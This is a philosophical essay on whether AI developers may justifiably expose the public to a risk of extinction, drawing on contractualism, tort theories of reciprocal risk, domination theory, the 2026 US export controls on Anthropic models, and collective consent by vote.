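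This account also explains why you can complain about the friend with the revolver even if he took away none of your options. On this account, AI developers don't need everyone's permission, but they must have a justification that would satisfy each person they put at risk. Publishing a safety plan is a start, but the plan must also be good enough, because a reckless driver wrongs the cyclist even if he sincerely believes he is careful.

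### The vaccine and the experiment

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint. On the *ex ante* view, defended by Aaron James, Kumar and Johann Frick, complaints depend on each person's prospects before anyone acts. On the *ex post* view, they depend on how people fare afterwards, including people who will foreseeably be harmed but whom nobody can yet identify. Scanlon originally held the ex post view and later moved towards the ex ante view.

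The main test case comes from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is time to produce only one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would independently give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children would die.

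An ex ante contractualist considers one child at a time. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) values full health for a girl called Ann at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine gives her 8 for certain. The second gives her a 99.9% chance of full health, which is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same holds for every other child. Whatever happens, one could tell every family that the choice was in their own child's interest.

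An ex post contractualist considers the thousand expected deaths, because it is practically certain that some children will die, even though nobody knows which. A dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so a simple ex post view requires choosing the first vaccine and leaving a million children with a paralysed leg. Similar reasoning would require grounding every airline, because falling debris will eventually injure somebody. Most people find this view much too strict.

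The ex ante view can look too permissive. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a rule that had worried Scanlon. Under this rule, the authorities pick a few people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Suppose they pick one person in 100,000, and the resulting medicine saves one in 1,000. Everyone's prospects improve, so it seems nobody could reject the rule beforehand.

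Frick answers by breaking a policy into steps and requiring a justification for each one. When officials come for the woman whose number was drawn, her prospects are terrible, and they can't tell her that taking her away is in her interest. The risky vaccine has no such step, because the nurse who gives each injection is still doing what is best for that child.

This requirement is useful for AI because companies develop it in stages. Suppose a company could justify starting to train a model when the risk seemed to be one in a million. If tests later indicated a 5% risk, the company could not defend releasing the model by saying that, when training began, everyone stood to gain. It would need a new justification based on what it had learned.

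Rüger thinks Frick's view still gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their heavy glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will disfigure the hostages, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. Contractualists would save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, anyone might be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why the colour of the boxes should make this difference. Yet he grants that the hostages would ask you to choose the weak box, which is a fairly good reason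 to do so.

Steuwer (2021) proposes in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that we ask whether the victim's fate is already settled. Suppose a dust cloud will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who has it, but that person already exists and is certain to die, so Steuwer would not discount her complaint. If a roulette wheel were to pick the victim by pure chance, no particular person would be certain to die, and every Californian's complaint would be tiny.

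Steuwer's distinction would help if we knew that an AI model would kill somebody but did not know whom. With extinction, we know that the victims would be everyone, but we don't know whether it will happen. If a flaw in a finished model is already bound to cause a catastrophe, everyone has a full complaint against its release, and otherwise nobody does. A developer can't find out which is true by redescribing the victims, so he still has to work with a probability.

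### Eighty million deaths or a chance of eight billion

Suppose a new technology exposes each of the world's eight billion people to a 1% risk of death. The risks might be independent, as with a drug that has rare and unpredictable side effects, or everyone might share a single risk, as with an AI system that has a 1% chance of killing everybody.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
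| Each person's chance of dying | 1% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 80 million | 80 million |
| Chance that somebody dies | practically 100% | 1% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1% |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | 1% of a complaint against death | 1% of a complaint against death |
| Strongest ex post complaint, discounted by likelihood | a full complaint against death | 1% of a complaint against death |

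With independent risks, the number of deaths would almost certainly be within 50,000 of 80 million.

An ex ante contractualist would treat the two cases alike if people cared only about their own survival. For someone with forty years left, a 1% risk of death shortens expected life by about five months, and she could reasonably accept it for a greater benefit. But people also care about other things. If the risks were independent, as with the drug, someone with a hundred friends and relatives would have a 63% chance of losing at least one of them. If the AI killed everyone at once, nobody would be left to grieve, but it might also destroy everything she hoped would outlast her, such as her children and her country. She may cite these reasons because they are personal, and people would differ on whether they feared the drug or the AI more.

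An ex post contractualist would strongly object to the drug. Millions of people would certainly die, and each of them would have a full complaint. Its defenders could answer only by pointing to people who would die without it. If the complaints on both sides were equally strong, Scanlon would side with the larger group. At the current death rate, the drug would have to prevent every death in the world for almost sixteen months to save as many people as it killed.

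It is less clear what an ex post contractualist should say about the shared risk. Endörfer thinks a harm is foreseeable if each of n people has roughly a 1/n chance of suffering it. He also describes this as a near certainty that at least one person will suffer it. The two versions are fairly close for independent risks, but they give very different results when everyone shares the risk. Under the first version, even a one-in-eight-billion risk of extinction would count as a foreseeable death, so nearly every large project might be forbidden. Under the second, even a 50% risk of extinction would not count as a foreseeable harm.

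Some ex post contractualists give full weight only to harms that are certain to occur. Steuwer objects that this gives too much importance to small possibilities. If a coin flip decides which of two people will suffer, the tiny chance that the coin lands on its edge and spares them both should not radically change the moral verdict. He suggests instead discounting a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be no victim.

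This sensible repair makes the theory far too lenient about extinction. Suppose engineers could remove the 1% risk by shutting down a data centre, but doing so would certainly kill one hospital patient whose life support depended on it. Her complaint would have its full strength, while each of the other eight billion people would have a complaint only a hundredth as strong. Contractualists can't add those complaints together, so the engineers would have to leave the data centre running. On the strictest version of the theory, they would have to do so even if the risk of extinction were 90%, because each other person's complaint would still be weaker than the patient's.

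The ex ante view has the same problem if the engineers know who the patient is. If they knew only that the shutdown would kill one person somewhere, each person's added risk would be one in eight billion, and the view would let them shut down the data centre. It is hard to believe that humanity's survival should depend on whether the engineers know who would die.

The kind of ex post view Rüger prefers would not help much. He discusses Frick's case in which rescuers can either save a trapped miner or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' individual risk of death from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Rüger notes that without it, the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60%. He thinks an ex post contractualist should consider how likely it is that enough miners will die to outweigh the trapped man's claim. For extinction, that likelihood is 1%, and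 it would be the same if the catastrophe threatened only two people instead of eight billion.

Some contractualists let a large group's complaints outweigh one person's, but only if each member's complaint is nearly as strong as hers. This view would probably permit the engineers to shut down the data centre at a 90% risk of extinction, but not at 1%.

Frick concedes that contractualism sometimes has to be supplemented. If there were a thousand other miners and about twenty of them could be expected to die, he would let the trapped man die, appealing to the much greater loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory becomes less useful if its defenders can turn to utilitarianism whenever they dislike the result. That criticism of the theory is fair, but it does not justify ignoring the difference between one death and eight billion.

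The ex post view is right that the shared risk is fairer than the drug in one respect. If a company sold the drug, it would knowingly let 80 million people die for the benefit of the rest. In an AI catastrophe, nobody would die so that others could enjoy the technology, and the developers would die too. But a fair gamble can still be terrible, and people may reasonably want extra protection against an outcome that nobody would survive.

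### When everyone stands to gain

An ex ante contractualist could permit frontier AI if it improved every person's prospects, on estimates that others had reason to trust, and if no safer way led to the same benefit. The last requirement may be the hardest for developers to meet. Kumar's defence of air travel assumes that airlines take due care and compensate anyone they injure. Compensation is impossible after extinction, so a similar defence of frontier AI would have to rest on due care alone. Endörfer cites a principle from Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk when a lower one would bring a similar benefit.

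If two years of safety research would halve the risk of extinction and delay the benefits by only two years, many people could reasonably reject going ahead now, though some, such as a patient who would die during the delay, could not. But developers who say AI should move more slowly, as both Amodei and Altman have, can hardly tell everyone else that the present pace is the safest way to get the benefits.

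A company might reply that stopping would not make anyone safer, because its rivals would continue. But Scanlon's test applies to principles for everyone's behaviour, not to one company's decision in isolation. A principle that let every developer race because the others were racing would give people much worse prospects than one that required them all to slow down. This gives each company a reason to support an agreement to slow down and to keep to it, though it does not show that one company must stop while others carry on.

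Even a good agreement might worsen some people's prospects. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) compares two industrial risks. In one, pollution exposes each of a million people to a 1 in 500,000 risk of fatal cancer. About two will die, but all of them can expect to benefit from the industry, so nobody can reasonably object. In the other, a gas company wants to drill near Morgan-Knapp's home. His plot is too small to interest the company, so he would bear some of the risk without being paid. He thinks he could reasonably reject the drilling even if it produced a large overall gain.

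A subsistence farmer with no access to the medicines that AI makes possible would bear the same risk of extinction as everyone else and get nothing in return. A developer can't justify that risk to her by pointing to how well other people will do. He might be able to justify it if governments and companies guaranteed her the medicines. The ex ante view thus gives governments and companies a reason to share the benefits widely as well as to reduce the risk.

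Morgan-Knapp sees that giving a veto to everyone whose prospects get worse would go too far, because almost any industry makes somebody's prospects slightly worse. Contractualists can avoid this by comparing the complaints of those people with the complaints of people who would lose if the project did not go ahead. But this comparison can also favour taking large risks. At a 30% risk, the grandmother described earlier gained 11 years of expected life while her grandson lost 4. A contractualist who looks only at the largest individual complaint might side with her. If she had three grandsons, their combined loss of 12 years would exceed her gain, but the contractualist might still side with her because contractualism does not allow adding their complaints together.

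The grandson could reply, and many contractualists would agree, that a complaint against being killed is stronger than a complaint against not being saved. A surgeon may not kill one patient to give another more years, even if the second would gain more than the first would lose. If AI developers are creating a danger and not just withholding a cure, the grandson's four years may outweigh his grandmother's eleven.

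In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) doubts that any contractualist theory can handle everyday risks. She concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up harms and benefits under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary conduct. Her criticism is strongest where everyone has similar prospects, as in the vaccine case. Where some people gain and others lose, contractualists do disagree with someone who looks only at the total, though the case of the three grandsons casts doubt on whether their answers are better.

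### Cautious people

Two people can have the same prospects and still disagree about whether to accept them. *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) argues that the ex ante view doesn't account for this, and that some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk it permits. The paper proposes calculating a population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below that level.

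Averaging people's risk limits can leave cautious people with very little protection. The average of Scott Aaronson's 2% limit and his imaginary neighbour's one in ten thousand is just over 1%. A developer could then impose a 1% risk on both of them, a hundred times what the neighbour would accept. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average a lot. If 99 people had the neighbour's limit and one person would accept a 97% risk, the average would be almost 1%. Using the median would prevent a few enthusiasts from having this effect, but up to half the population might still face a larger risk than they wanted.

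A contractualist could instead ask how cautious a person may be before her refusal becomes unreasonable. Someone who objects to her neighbours making toast because it might start a fire is plainly too cautious, but someone who turns down a longer life because it carries a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone she loves will die is not obviously making a mistake. If her caution is reasonable, a developer can't dismiss her complaint just because most people would accept more risk. But if every reasonable attitude counts, so does that of a dying patient who would gladly take the risk, and the developer can't satisfy both.

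### Whose estimate

The ex ante view requires a probability, and people disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Part of the disagreement comes from how they describe the risk. A contributor to Jotwell gives the example of a railway employee who pushes a passenger onto a train. The push seems extremely unlikely to injure someone standing far away, but such an injury is easy to foresee if we describe the passenger as carrying dynamite.

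A developer might say he is releasing a slightly better chatbot, and that hundreds of earlier releases killed nobody. A critic might say he is building something more capable than its makers without knowing how to control it, and that there is no reassuring record for doing that. John Oberdiek's epistemic contractualism addresses the problem of choosing between such descriptions, roughly by applying the contractualist test to the description itself. People should describe a risk in a way that those exposed to it could not reasonably reject. Those exposed could surely reject a description that leaves out what makes the activity dangerous.

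A developer also can't choose whichever risk estimate suits him. Suppose he thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. His overall estimate is then about 5%, so he can't justify the project to others as though the risk were 1 in 10,000. If he privately believes the risk is 10%, he also can't reassure them with a sceptic's estimate of nearly zero. The sceptic may be right, but the developer should act on his own estimate, just as a driver who thinks his brakes have probably failed should stop even if a mechanic disagrees.

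An outsider's fear isn't automatically a credible estimate of the risk. But Häggström's demand that developers carry the burden of proof is reasonable, because they chose to create the risk and know far more about their models than outsiders do.

### People who are not yet born

Many people think the worst thing about extinction is that it would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Contractualists have trouble accounting for this, because someone who never exists can't complain of having lost anything. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that, on the ex ante view, any particular future person has such a tiny chance of existing that her claim to our help is extremely weak, even if future people matter as much as present ones. It concludes that contractualists should generally give money to charities that distribute malaria nets rather than to efforts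 to prevent extinction.

The essay compares two ways of helping people. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion gives each living person very little, while a malaria net may save a child's life. This comparison is about whom to help, so it doesn't show that imposing AI risk is a minor concern. If a developer creates a 1% risk of extinction, each living person's complaint against the developer is ten million times stronger than their claim to the donor's help, and it doesn't depend on anyone who is not yet born.

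Other existential catastrophes would leave people alive in a world over which humanity had permanently lost control. Those people could complain about their lives, though a developer might point out that most of them would never have been born if history had gone differently. Contractualists who think in terms of standpoints can reply that whoever is born a century from now will have reason to want a say in how their society is run.

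Scanlon did not claim that what we owe to each other is all of morality. Someone can believe that the end of music, science and family life would be a catastrophe without believing that it would wrong the people who were never born to enjoy them. On that view, a developer could have a strong moral reason to stop even if the developer's justification satisfied everyone now alive.

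## Reciprocal risks and unchecked power over others

Under the old common-law rule, a man whose dog bites you owes you nothing unless he was careless or knew that it was vicious. If he keeps a tiger, he must pay for any harm it does, however strong the cage. The difference could be explained by whether neighbours impose similar risks on each other. Most people have pets, children or friends who put others at some small risk, and these risks roughly cancel out, but the tiger's owner imposes a risk that nobody else in the street imposes on him. This explanation is more direct than a contractualist one, which would compare the objections that each neighbour might raise to a principle.

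### Risks that nobody returns

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built a theory of accident law on this idea. He wanted to explain *strict liability*, under which people pay for harm they caused even if they took reasonable care. On his account, a victim has a right to compensation when her injury comes from a risk greater in degree and different in kind from any she imposed on the person who injured her.

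In the first of Fletcher's two leading cases, an English landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. In the second, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock in Minnesota during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, so the captain had acted reasonably. Both defendants had to pay. Fletcher thinks neither would have been liable if the risks had been mutual, for instance if the reservoir had stood among the many dams of a textile district, or if two ships had tied up to the same buoy.

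Fletcher sees a principle behind the cases, modelled on one of Rawls's, that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with equal security for everyone else. Under the rival approach, victims bear the loss themselves if the risk does society more good than harm. Fletcher (1986) later described his own approach as Kantian and the rival as utilitarian.

Under George Fletcher's reciprocity test, developing frontier AI is like keeping a tiger, because it exposes other people to a risk they don't impose in return. A few companies create the risk, and a farmer in Kenya does nothing comparable to them. The chance that AI could cure cancer doesn't make the risk reciprocal. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the captain had an excellent reason to keep his ship at the dock during a storm, but the shipowner still had to pay for the damage to the dock.

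Fletcher's remedy is milder than his principle, though. He would not normally let the victim stop the activity, only claim damages afterwards, because he thinks society often needs some people to bear more risk than others. Damages could work after an AI disaster that left the courts functioning, but not after extinction. Fletcher calls compensation a surrogate for equal security. If compensation is bound to fail, there is a strong case for protecting that security by preventing the harm, although this extends a theory he designed for accidents after which a lawsuit is still possible.

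He also allows for excuses. In one case, a court excused a cab driver who endangered a crowd of pedestrians by leaping from his moving cab to escape a gunman. If Stuart Russell is right that investors would fire any AI chief executive who slowed down alone, the executives might plead compulsion too. That plea would be weak, because losing a job as chief executive is much less serious than being threatened with a gun. Developers also can't plead ignorance, because they have described the danger in public.

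Even a good excuse would only protect the executives from blame. Fletcher stresses that excusing someone, unlike justifying what he did, gives nobody permission to do it again. In one of his examples, a man sounded his horn in fog to warn a tug, but a freak misunderstanding led the tug to run aground. The man was blameless, but Fletcher thinks one would have wanted a court to stop him if it could have acted instantly, and courts and governments have much more time to stop an AI company.

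### The pilot dies too

A developer could object that he is unlike the owner of a reservoir on a hill. If his AI kills everyone, he and his children will die too, so perhaps the risk is mutual.

Fletcher's treatment of aircraft answers this fairly well. Under the rules he describes, pilots and owners are strictly liable for damage on the ground but not for mid-air collisions. A pilot who crashes into a house will probably die, and may be more likely to die than the people inside, but the risk is still nonreciprocal because the homeowner does nothing to endanger the plane. Fletcher's test depends on who creates a risk, even if that person could also be harmed by it.

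| Who is involved | Does each side endanger the other? | Could one accident kill both? | Is the risk reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two pilots in the same airspace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A pilot and a homeowner below | No, only the pilot does | Yes | No |
| Two frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| A frontier developer and a farmer | No, only the developer does | Yes | No |

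If five companies each add an independent 2% risk of extinction, together they expose everyone alive to a 9.6% risk. Each founder imposes 2% on the other four and faces 7.8% from them, so the founders have little reason to complain about one another. The farmer faces the full 9.6% and imposes no risk in return. This fits Fletcher's view that a risk can be reciprocal within a small group, even one of negligent drivers, without being reciprocal towards anyone outside it.

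Sharing the danger gives a developer a reason to be careful. Passengers trust a pilot partly because he is on board. A pilot makes himself safer by flying carefully, but a developer who expects his rivals to build the same thing may think stopping would hardly reduce his own danger. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to build superintelligence because he believes it would happen anyway. Someone who believes this can be terrified of dying and still see no selfish reason to stop, while profit and glory give him a reason to continue. The same paper quotes Sam Altman, who runs one of the companies trying to build superintelligence, calling it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

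A drunk driver with his own children in the back seat also shares the danger, but pedestrians don't usually count that in his favour.

### Apples for pears

Unlike the mine owner, however, who got nothing from the reservoir, the public gets some benefit from AI. Fletcher's test does not account for this difference, but Sven Ove Hansson's rule for when others may override a person's right against risk does. Hansson develops this rule in stages in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004).

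He starts with the rule that a risk is acceptable if someone's benefit outweighs it. This would let planners endanger one person for another's benefit, so he tries requiring that the person at risk be the one who benefits. But she gains nothing from strangers' driving, so under this rule she could stop all the traffic in Stockholm. He therefore allows people to exchange risks. Others may endanger her by driving because she may endanger them by driving, and everyone benefits from having cars.

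So far, the rule lets people exchange only risks of the same kind, or "apples for apples", as Hansson puts it. But a factory near your home may pollute your air to make something you never buy, while a distant factory pollutes other people's air to make something you use every day. Everyone might gain from the whole arrangement even if no one gains from the factory near their own home. Hansson therefore widens the rule to permit a social system of risk-taking that works to each person's advantage.

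In the last stage, Hansson adds fairness. He imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. The wider rule would permit this, so Hansson also requires that each person at risk receive a fair share of the advantages.

Under this rule, a developer doesn't have to show that the farmer imposes a similar risk on him. He can say that she belongs to a world in which people take risks for one another, that vaccines and fertiliser have already made her life better, and that AI continues this exchange. This is a much better defence than saying that he might die too.

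But ordinary exchanges work because they involve many small risks, so good and bad luck tend to even out over a lifetime. Hansson similarly says that applying a policy of minimising expected deaths across many decisions evens out chance effects, but that nothing could even out a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. A 10% risk of extinction equals the risk of death from about 850 years of American road traffic. Whatever the farmer has gained from vaccines, a risk that size would need a separate and very large benefit in return.

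She also has to get a fair share of it. Dividing Anthropic's $1.5 trillion market value equally among everyone alive would give each person a single payment of about $190. That greatly understates what AI could be worth to her, because customers can gain far more from a product than its maker earns. But it suggests that she can't expect to get her share through profits. She would need cheap medicines, better crops or public services that reach her, and at present nobody guarantees them.

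If the risk were one in a billion, a few useful medicines might be enough. At one in ten, the system would have to offer her something like the centuries of healthy life in Nick Bostrom's models, and she could still ask why she shouldn't have them later at a lower risk. Under Hansson's rule, a developer has to give sufficient reasons for exposing this particular woman to the risk, not just reasons for accepting it in general.

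### The kind master

Two drunk drivers speeding towards each other impose the same risk on one another, and both act wrongly. Reciprocity alone doesn't explain why. Maheshwari and Nyholm think part of the reason is that each driver has taken power over the other's life without any right to do so, which they call *domination*.

The idea comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Its best-known living defender, Philip Pettit, thinks people are unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, whether or not they use it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. He can go out, but only as long as the master stays willing. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of an open door, which is not enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can close it.

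Power counts as unchecked, or *arbitrary*, when someone can use it at will and with impunity. He needs nobody's permission beforehand, and he faces no serious penalty afterwards. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, a dominating risk imposition typically has three features:

- **A difference in power.** The person at risk can't do the same in return. The drunk drivers show that this feature is common but not essential.
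- **Dependency.** She can't leave the relationship without paying a high price.
- **Arbitrariness.** The people at risk have no control over how others use the power to endanger them.

The residents of Chandler, Arizona, who complained that nobody had asked them to join a beta test of self-driving cars, fit this description well. Companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter safety rules, such as California. No law required anyone to consult the residents, and the technical and legal details made it hard for them to object. The father of the boy whom a car had nearly hit said, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." Some of his neighbours risked prison by slashing the cars' tyres.

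In another of Maheshwari and Nyholm's cases, cleaners at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained in March 2020 that contractors had sent them into rooms without telling them that people with COVID-19 had used them. Amazon had kept its technical and financial staff fully informed. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" She had not been infected, but she was also asking about future shifts.

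AI developers have more power over the public than the car companies had over Chandler. A resident could, with some difficulty, move to a town without self-driving cars, but nobody can move away from an existential risk. The Kenyan farmer's position is also simpler than the cleaner's. One objection to Maheshwari and Nyholm is that the cleaner's employer already dominated her, so the risk was only a symptom of that domination. They reply that exposing her to infection deepened the domination and extended it from her pay to her health. The farmer has no earlier relationship with the AI company, which gains power over her by putting her at risk.

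On this view, good intentions don't remove the wrong. Suppose a company's conscientious founders test every model carefully and would cancel a release if it looked dangerous. The public is much safer with them than with reckless founders, but it stays safe only while they remain in charge and don't change their minds. The risk doesn't have to be large, either. A company that cuts the risk from one in ten to one in 10,000 makes people much safer, but they still have no say in whether the risk goes up again next year.

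The analogy with the kind master is imperfect. He could choose to beat the enslaved man, whereas a developer who causes a catastrophe will almost certainly have been trying to avoid it. But a developer can choose how much danger to put people in, and Maheshwari and Nyholm count putting people in danger as interference. They argue that in Chandler, the boy's father lost the option of walking safely in his neighbourhood, even though no car hit him.

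### Frisbees and children

If deciding alone to endanger somebody amounts to domination, people who throw a frisbee in a park may be dominating everyone nearby. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this gives some reason not to throw it, but that the benefits outweigh that reason. This is in tension with their claim elsewhere that a risk imposition that creates a dominating relationship is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. If fun in the park can outweigh domination, a developer will say that a cure for cancer can too. They think the future benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the Chandler family's complaint, but they don't explain how to weigh the two.

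They could give a better answer with their own two conditions. Frisbee players and drivers don't act with impunity. A driver needs a licence, obeys rules that voters can change, and faces the police and the courts if he runs someone over. If those checks work, ordinary driving involves little domination, and the drunk driver acts wrongly partly because he ignores them.

Children raise the opposite problem, because the account leaves out some serious wrongs done to them. Maheshwari and Nyholm mention a parent who smokes in a small flat and the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of twin girls. Neither act seems wrong mainly because it violates a baby's freedom from domination, and Pettit meant his theory for relations among adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that imposing risk can be wrong for several reasons, including a failure of care. This is sensible, but it limits what domination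 can explain about AI risk, because about a quarter of the people AI might kill are under fifteen.

Maheshwari and Nyholm would add to Hansson's rule the condition that a fair system of risk-taking must not involve domination. Under this condition, people at risk need protections, a say in the decision, and ways to contest it and hold someone accountable. How much of this they have depends on the law, which has been changing quickly for AI.

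### Who can stop a developer in late 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that companies may ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence, so on paper a company could still release any model it liked.

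Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government let some organisations back in on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI appeared to take note and, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group on 26 June. The administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only.

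These events show that frontier developers don't have complete impunity, since a single letter took a company's best products off the market. But the letter was a poor example of how to check their power. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal standard for using it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials acted without a formal test or agreed threshold, apparently after Amazon warned them about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Just Security pointed out that it was also unclear why they had singled out Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February.

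The administration reportedly finished its framework in August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. The center firmly opposes this administration, but its concern applies to any president. The public can't use a secret framework to control either the companies or the government. The June order concerned the use of two finished models, so it did not stop anyone from training a more dangerous one.

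Other laws have clearer rules but less force. California can fine developers who break its law on safety plans and incident reports, but only up to a million dollars per violation, which is negligible for a company worth $1.5 trillion. Colorado's law covers algorithmic discrimination, and according to Pillsbury, the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit challenging it by xAI, Musk's AI company. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or order them to withdraw a model from the European market. But a company could respond by leaving Europe, and Europeans would still be exposed to whatever it built elsewhere.

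In Fletcher's theory, liability is the natural response to a nonreciprocal risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes holding developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear power, where the law also regulates how a company organises itself, and on cybersecurity, where it favours a duty to keep monitoring and patching a product.

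*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes such plans. It compares AI to electricity, on which everything else will depend, and objects that any liability regime would probably make developers pay even if they had been careful. Power companies are not sued when a customer misuses electricity. This is a reasonable point about misuse, but the paper accepts that a power company should pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire. An AI system that escapes its developer's control is more like the faulty line than the misused electricity. On Fletcher's account, making a careful developer pay would not be a defect, since the careful ship's captain also had to pay.

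Liability also stops adding deterrence once a disaster would bankrupt the company. If damages were ten million dollars per death, 150,000 deaths would cost as much as Anthropic is worth. A company that might kill eight billion people has no more to lose in court than one that might kill 150,000, so liability is least effective at deterring the worst accidents.

### When the doorkeeper is a foreign government

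A stronger and fairer American law could put real limits on developers. Americans could vote for the people who wrote it, lobby them, and challenge their decisions in court, but the farmer in Kenya could not. She would be safer if the US government used its power well, which matters a great deal, but she would then depend on a president's goodwill instead of a founder's.

The June controls show that this goodwill may not extend far to foreigners. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that they applied to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says they also applied to people defending allied countries against cyberattacks. When the government eased the controls, the Commerce Secretary decided which "trusted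 partners" could have Mythos 5 back. Officials had reasons to worry about misuse, but the order took a benefit of AI away from people abroad and left them exposed to any danger from its development, the reverse of what Hansson's rule requires.

Americans are in much the same position towards China. The US government can't order DeepSeek or Moonshot to stop training a model, and an American who fears what they might build has no vote in China.

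Other countries could respond by building frontier AI of their own. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the June order's message as a warning not to build one's future on American AI, and *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the order set off a wider push for national systems. A country with its own models would no longer lose access whenever US policy changed, but it would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by American AI and would add a risk of its own. The risk would be more nearly reciprocal among nations, and everyone would be in much greater danger. If twenty developers, instead of five, each created an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would rise from 9.6% to 33%.

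An international agreement could make people in other countries less dependent on those who build AI, without adding more developers. It would have to let other states inspect the companies and object to what they found, and the United States or China would have to face consequences for withdrawing. Otherwise, people elsewhere would still depend on the goodwill of those who hold power over them.

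## Consent by a whole population

Ten friends own a boat and have always decided where to sail by vote. One evening, six of them vote to sail home through a storm. They do the other four no wrong if those four can stay in the harbour and take the train. But if the six lock them in the cabin and set off, the vote does little to justify it, even though the six face the same danger.

A patient who consents to surgery gives up her own right to complain. Collective consent also takes that right away from people who said no. This makes it an attractive way to justify AI risk, because it would leave the decision to the people at risk without giving each of them a veto. But a majority needs some source of authority besides its size. If six strangers in the street outvote four others on who should keep the four's wallets, the vote gives the six no right to take them.

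### When a vote can bind the people who lost it

Voters have to know roughly what they are deciding. They should know that some developers put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, that critics consider such figures baseless, and that a slower pace might bring most of the same benefits. They don't need to understand how a language model works, just as jurors don't need to understand ballistics. Juries often reach verdicts after hearing expert witnesses contradict each other, so disagreement among experts doesn't rule out an informed vote.

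For a vote to count as consent, a "no" must also have some effect. If companies would build the same models whatever the result, a vote in favour doesn't authorise anything. Kenyans could vote unanimously against superintelligence without stopping anyone from building it, and Americans could stop American companies but not Chinese ones. Only the few countries that host frontier developers could refuse with much effect, and they would have to do it together, but most of the people at risk live outside those countries.

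The wording of the question also matters. "Should AI cure cancer?" and "Should companies be free to risk everyone's life?" would probably produce opposite majorities, so neither a developer nor a campaign for a ban should write the question. It also has to specify a model and a level of risk, because people who approve one model at an estimated risk of one in a million have not approved its successor at one in a hundred.

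Even a well-run vote can't authorise everything. A town has no right to vote to test a dangerous drug on the residents north of the river. Imposing a risk of extinction is less objectionable in one respect, because the majority would bear it too. But the same risk can be a good bet for old voters and a bad one for young voters, so sharing it doesn't guarantee that the majority has treated everyone fairly.

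One remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, partly because constitutional changes are hard to undo. That reason applies even more strongly to extinction, which is impossible to undo. But a two-thirds rule would let just over a third of voters delay AI for everyone else, while about 62 million people die every year. If AI could have saved some of them, the delay would be irreversible for them too. Still, the survivors can vote again the next year with better information, which would be impossible after an extinction.

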